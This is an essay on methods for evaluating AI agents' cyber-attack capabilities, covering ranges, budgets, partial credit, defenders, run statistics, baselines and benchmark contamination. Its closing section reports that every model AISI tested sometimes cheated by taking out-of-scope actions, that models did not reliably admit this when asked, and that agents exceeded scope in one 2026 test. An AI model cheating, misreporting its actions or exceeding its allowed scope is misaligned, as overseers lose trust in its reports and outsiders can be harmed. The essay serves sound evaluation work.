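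A planted route also needs false leads around it. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) notes that capture-the-flag tasks rarely contain serious ones. Ghanem also thinks software that generates ranges from ready-made parts tends to lose the connections between them, such as a document on one machine that describes another part of the network. An agent that never has to notice such clues may look better at exploring than it is.

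The agent's starting position determines whether the test measures breaking in, moving around inside, or both. Suppose an agent gets into a network from outside 20% of the time, and once inside reaches its target 90% of the time. It would then succeed in 18% of tests that start outside the network and 90% of tests that start inside. Someone who saw only the 18% might conclude that the agent was bad at every stage, while someone who saw only the 90% might conclude that companies were nearly defenceless.

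Ghanem says that AISI's early 2025 ranges started just after the attacker had gained access. The next version of Zero Energy will test attackers that start without access as well as attackers that start with it. Multiplying the two success rates will give only a rough estimate of the success rate for the whole attack, because some ways of gaining access leave an attacker better placed than others.

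### How much the agent may spend

If an evaluator stops an agent too early, the score reflects the limit more than the agent. Here are the scores of two hypothetical models:

| Token budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 30% | 40% |
| 20 million | 36% | 41% |
| 40 million | 42% | 41% |

A test with only the smallest budget would rank B well ahead. The full table shows that B has levelled off, while A gains six points with each doubling of the budget and would probably gain more at 80 million. The evaluator should therefore report A's 42% as a lower bound.

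METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, similarly says that a score can be reported on its own if extra spending barely changes it, but that the metric has to account for spending if the returns are high. Returns are high on AISI's narrow cyber tasks, so a single score without its budget would not be very informative. The evaluator also has to limit spending, and the threat model suggests a limit of roughly what the attacker would be willing to pay.

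### Partial credit or the whole attack

A test that counts only completed attacks can miss a model that is close to completing one. Before any model had finished The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, every model would have scored zero on such a test, although some got much further than others. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, averaged 16 steps without ever finishing.

Ghanem describes two ways to record an agent's progress through a task. An evaluator can divide the task into checkpoints in advance, or use an automatic grader to identify where the agent got stuck from the record of its attempt. AISI also had experts steer a model through a hard task. This doesn't produce a proper score, but a model that needs one small hint is clearly closer to success than one that needs a hint at every step.

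Partial credit can overstate an agent's capability. An agent that completes half the steps may have done none of the damage, because the valuable data is usually at the end. OpenAI's 100% on ExploitBench also counted lesser capabilities along with full exploits. It is best to publish both partial credit and full completion. On a network without a planted attack route, the designer can't list the steps beforehand, so partial credit has to rest on a more general measure, such as how many machines the agent controls.

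Finding a hidden string is a measure of success that is easy to grade, but Ghanem would also check whether the agent can get the data out of the network or change something in the outside world.

### Adding a defender

If an evaluation has no defender, a careful agent and a noisy one can get the same score. Ghanem says the first thing to check when assessing these risks is probably whether an agent can avoid a monitoring system, yet few capture-the-flag tasks include good monitoring.

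Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran the same attacker with and without AI defenders, which is the right comparison. Defenders that improve along with the attacker may keep scores below 100%, but they make the scores harder to interpret. If attacker and defender improve equally, the score stays at, say, 40% for years while the attacker becomes far more dangerous to everyone with older defences. An evaluator needs to keep one defender unchanged to measure progress, and needs a defender like the ones companies use to estimate current risk.

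A cheaper option is to install monitoring that records alerts without acting on them. In a 15-hour attack, an attentive security team would have had plenty of time to respond if the first alert came after 40 minutes, but probably not if it came after 14 hours. Some runs still need a real response, because the recording can't show how the agent would have adapted once someone blocked it.

### How many runs?

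Language-model agents behave differently from run to run, so a single success or failure may be due to chance. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs, but its true success rate could still be below 100%.

The exact two-sided 95% interval answers this by leaving out every rate that makes the result too surprising. It allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of 12 successes in 12 runs is *p*^12. The lower end of the interval is the rate at which this chance equals 2.5%:

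*p*^12 = 0.025, so *p* = 0.025^(1/12) ≈ 0.735.

The interval therefore runs from about 74% to 100%. (If only the lower end matters, putting the whole 5% there gives a bound of about 78%.) A perfect record over 12 runs is strong evidence that the model usually succeeds on this network, but it is also consistent with a failure rate of one in five.

Raising the lower bound much further takes many more runs. The last column uses the median cost of a run on Zero Energy, $168:

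| Runs, all successful | Lower bound | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | $840 |
| 12 | 74% | $2,016 |
| 36 | 90% | $6,048 |
| 72 | 95% | $12,096 |
| 368 | 99% | $61,824 |

A few failed runs are also weak evidence. If a model fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 31%, which is a concern if attackers can try again. A company that wants to show that its model can't do something needs far more than ten runs.

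Intervals also make readers less likely to read too much into small differences. One version of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and another in six, but the intervals for their success rates, 7% to 65% and 26% to 88%, overlap a great deal.

An evaluator who stops as soon as the results look impressive will overstate the success rate. If the true rate is 50%, for example, someone who stops at the first success will report a perfect score half the time. It is much better to stop when the estimate is precise or stable enough. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that does this and continues testing where the uncertainty is high.

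More runs on one network don't show how an agent would do on others. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half of all networks and always fails on the rest. Twelve runs on a single network will give either 12 successes or none, and either result will look very certain. One run on each of 12 networks will give about six successes, which is much closer to the agent's overall success rate of 50%. When money is short, it is usually better to add networks than to repeat runs.

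### What should the agent be compared with?

A success rate is hard to interpret alone, because even weak agents score high on an easy test. Suppose an agent takes over 60 of 100 test networks. How impressive this is depends on whether other methods could do the same.

The weakest baseline is a program that picks actions at random. If it takes over two of the networks and the agent takes over 60, luck doesn't explain the agent's result. This baseline suits reinforcement-learning programs, which choose from a fixed list of actions. It is less useful for a language-model agent, because random text is almost never a valid command and would score about zero on any test. Beating random choice also doesn't rule out brute force. In the *PenGym* experiments, trying every action in order took about half as many steps as random choice, so it was the harder baseline to beat.

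A standard fuzzer or scanner shows what attackers can already do without a language model. If a scanner and a few hand-written rules compromise 45 of the networks, the agent's advantage is much smaller than the 60 networks it compromised. How much the agent adds depends on how many of those 45 it also compromised. If it compromised all of them, it adds 15 networks. If it compromised only 20 of them, it adds 40, and an attacker using both tools could compromise 85. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, for example, the teams' systems added 22 planted bugs to the 34 that ordinary fuzzing found.

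Comparing a machine learning system with an older tool comes closest to separating learned skill from brute search, provided both get similar money or time and someone competent sets up the older tool. The dispute over NEUZZ shows how easily a faulty setup can decide the result. Even a fair comparison doesn't measure uplift, which also depends on what people do with the tools.

Running an older model on the same tasks, with the same budget and tools, measures progress because the difficulty stays fixed. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on its vulnerability research and exploitation tasks, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that the two scored almost the same on evasion. The newer model therefore seems better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but not much better at avoiding detection. The comparison can't show what caused the improvement, and if both models score below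 the scanner, the progress may not matter much yet.

Human experts are the most expensive baseline. If experts with the same access and hours take control of 55 of the networks, it is fair to say that the agent could do this part of an expert's job. METR adds that comparing agents with people helps evaluators generalise to entirely new tasks. Public contests supply human results for free, but AISI has to get people to attempt its own tasks.

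Rating tasks by the years of experience they require is convenient, but it measures how hard they are for people. AISI reports that in 2023 models could do apprentice-level tasks, which need less than a year of experience, and that in 2025 they began to complete tasks that typically need over ten years. Irregular's results showed that models can do better on tasks labelled "hard" than on those labelled "medium". METR also expects many human benchmarks to become less useful as models become very good. Once an agent beats every available expert, comparing it with them no longer measures its improvement.

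### Why capture-the-flag tasks wore out

Capture-the-flag tasks were the standard measure for several years because a computer can grade them instantly. In May 2024, AISI (2024) reported that the best models solved just over half of a set aimed at high-school students. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that success rates on one collection of tasks rose from 6% to over 75% within 20 months. They also cite Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93% on Cybench with a single attempt per task.

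GPT-5's contest results come from the middle of this rise. In 2025, Reworr and colleagues entered GPT-5 in the qualifying round of ASIS CTF, one of the year's highest-rated events. It placed 25th of the 368 teams that solved at least one challenge. It was in the top three for a third of the contest before other teams overtook it. This suggests it quickly solved what it could and then got stuck. It also beat about 90% of the teams in two other contests.

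The organisers had written new challenges, so GPT-5 couldn't have memorised the solutions. The speed comparison is less convincing. On one cryptography challenge, GPT-5 took 35 minutes, the fastest team took 25 minutes, and the median successful team took nearly six hours. But Reworr and colleagues counted the teams' time from the moment the challenge was published, including any hours spent asleep or on other challenges.

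A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it, and it can then no longer measure how good they are. Suppose one model solves 97 of 100 tasks and another solves 99. The difference could easily be chance. But if 97% and 99% were their true success rates on each step of a 32-step attack, with no retries, the first model would complete the attack about 38% of the time and the second about 72%.

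Leaked answers make a score too high at any level. Contestants like to publish their solutions, which then end up in training data. If a share *c* of the tasks has leaked, the model solves all of those, and its true success rate on new tasks is *s*, then

measured score = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *s*.

A model that would otherwise score 40% scores 55% if a quarter of the tasks have leaked and it solves all of them. Leaks inflate weak models' scores the most, so they also make models look more alike than they are.

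Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues list three remedies that researchers have tried. The first is to test models in live competitions, as Reworr and colleagues did. The second is to rewrite old tasks so that they look different but work the same way. This prevents simple recall, but a model may still recognise the underlying trick. The third is to build tasks from new vulnerabilities, as in OpenAI's rebuilt version of ExploitBench.

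New tasks stop being a fair test once a model trains on text about them, so evaluators have to keep replacing them. Scores on the replacements can't be compared with earlier scores unless the evaluators also run some older models on the new tasks, which is another reason to keep an older model as a baseline.

### From single tasks to ranges

AISI moved to ranges partly because of leaks and saturation, but Ghanem's main complaint is that capture-the-flag tasks leave out much of what a real attacker does. Most run on Linux servers, while offices also use Windows. The network is usually flat (every machine can reach every other), so a quick scan reveals all of it. The agent seldom has to explore for long, abandon a plan, or use something it learned in one place to get into another.

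Contest organisers have a sensible reason to leave this work out, because much of it is boring to play. But attackers may spend most of their time on the boring parts, so AI might help them most there.

Ghanem concedes that one could add these features to capture-the-flag tasks one at a time. AISI decided to build from scratch because existing ranges didn't fit either. Some suited the reinforcement-learning programs of the early 2020s, and others were for training people and allowed too few choices, since each mainly taught how to exploit a particular weakness. People who can build a realistic company network are also hard to find, because most are busy defending companies' networks.

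Ranges also saturate, as Zero Energy did the first time AISI used it. A success remains useful because it conclusively shows that the model can do at least that much, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues. Thesis9 reports that AISI likewise describes the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That floor applies only to what the models can do on that network.

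### When agents don't follow the rules

An agent may also reach the goal in a way the designer didn't intend, and the score then measures the wrong skill. AISI calls this cheating when the agent's action is out of scope, and found that every model it checked had tried it. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked, so evaluators have to read the records of successful runs before counting those runs as successes.

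Real attackers have internet access, so a test without it may underestimate what they can do. But an agent with internet access can look up published solutions, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that their agent retrieved such write-ups.

A cyber evaluation can also put outsiders at risk. In July 2026, agents went beyond the intended scope in 10 of the 122 runs of one AISI test, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).
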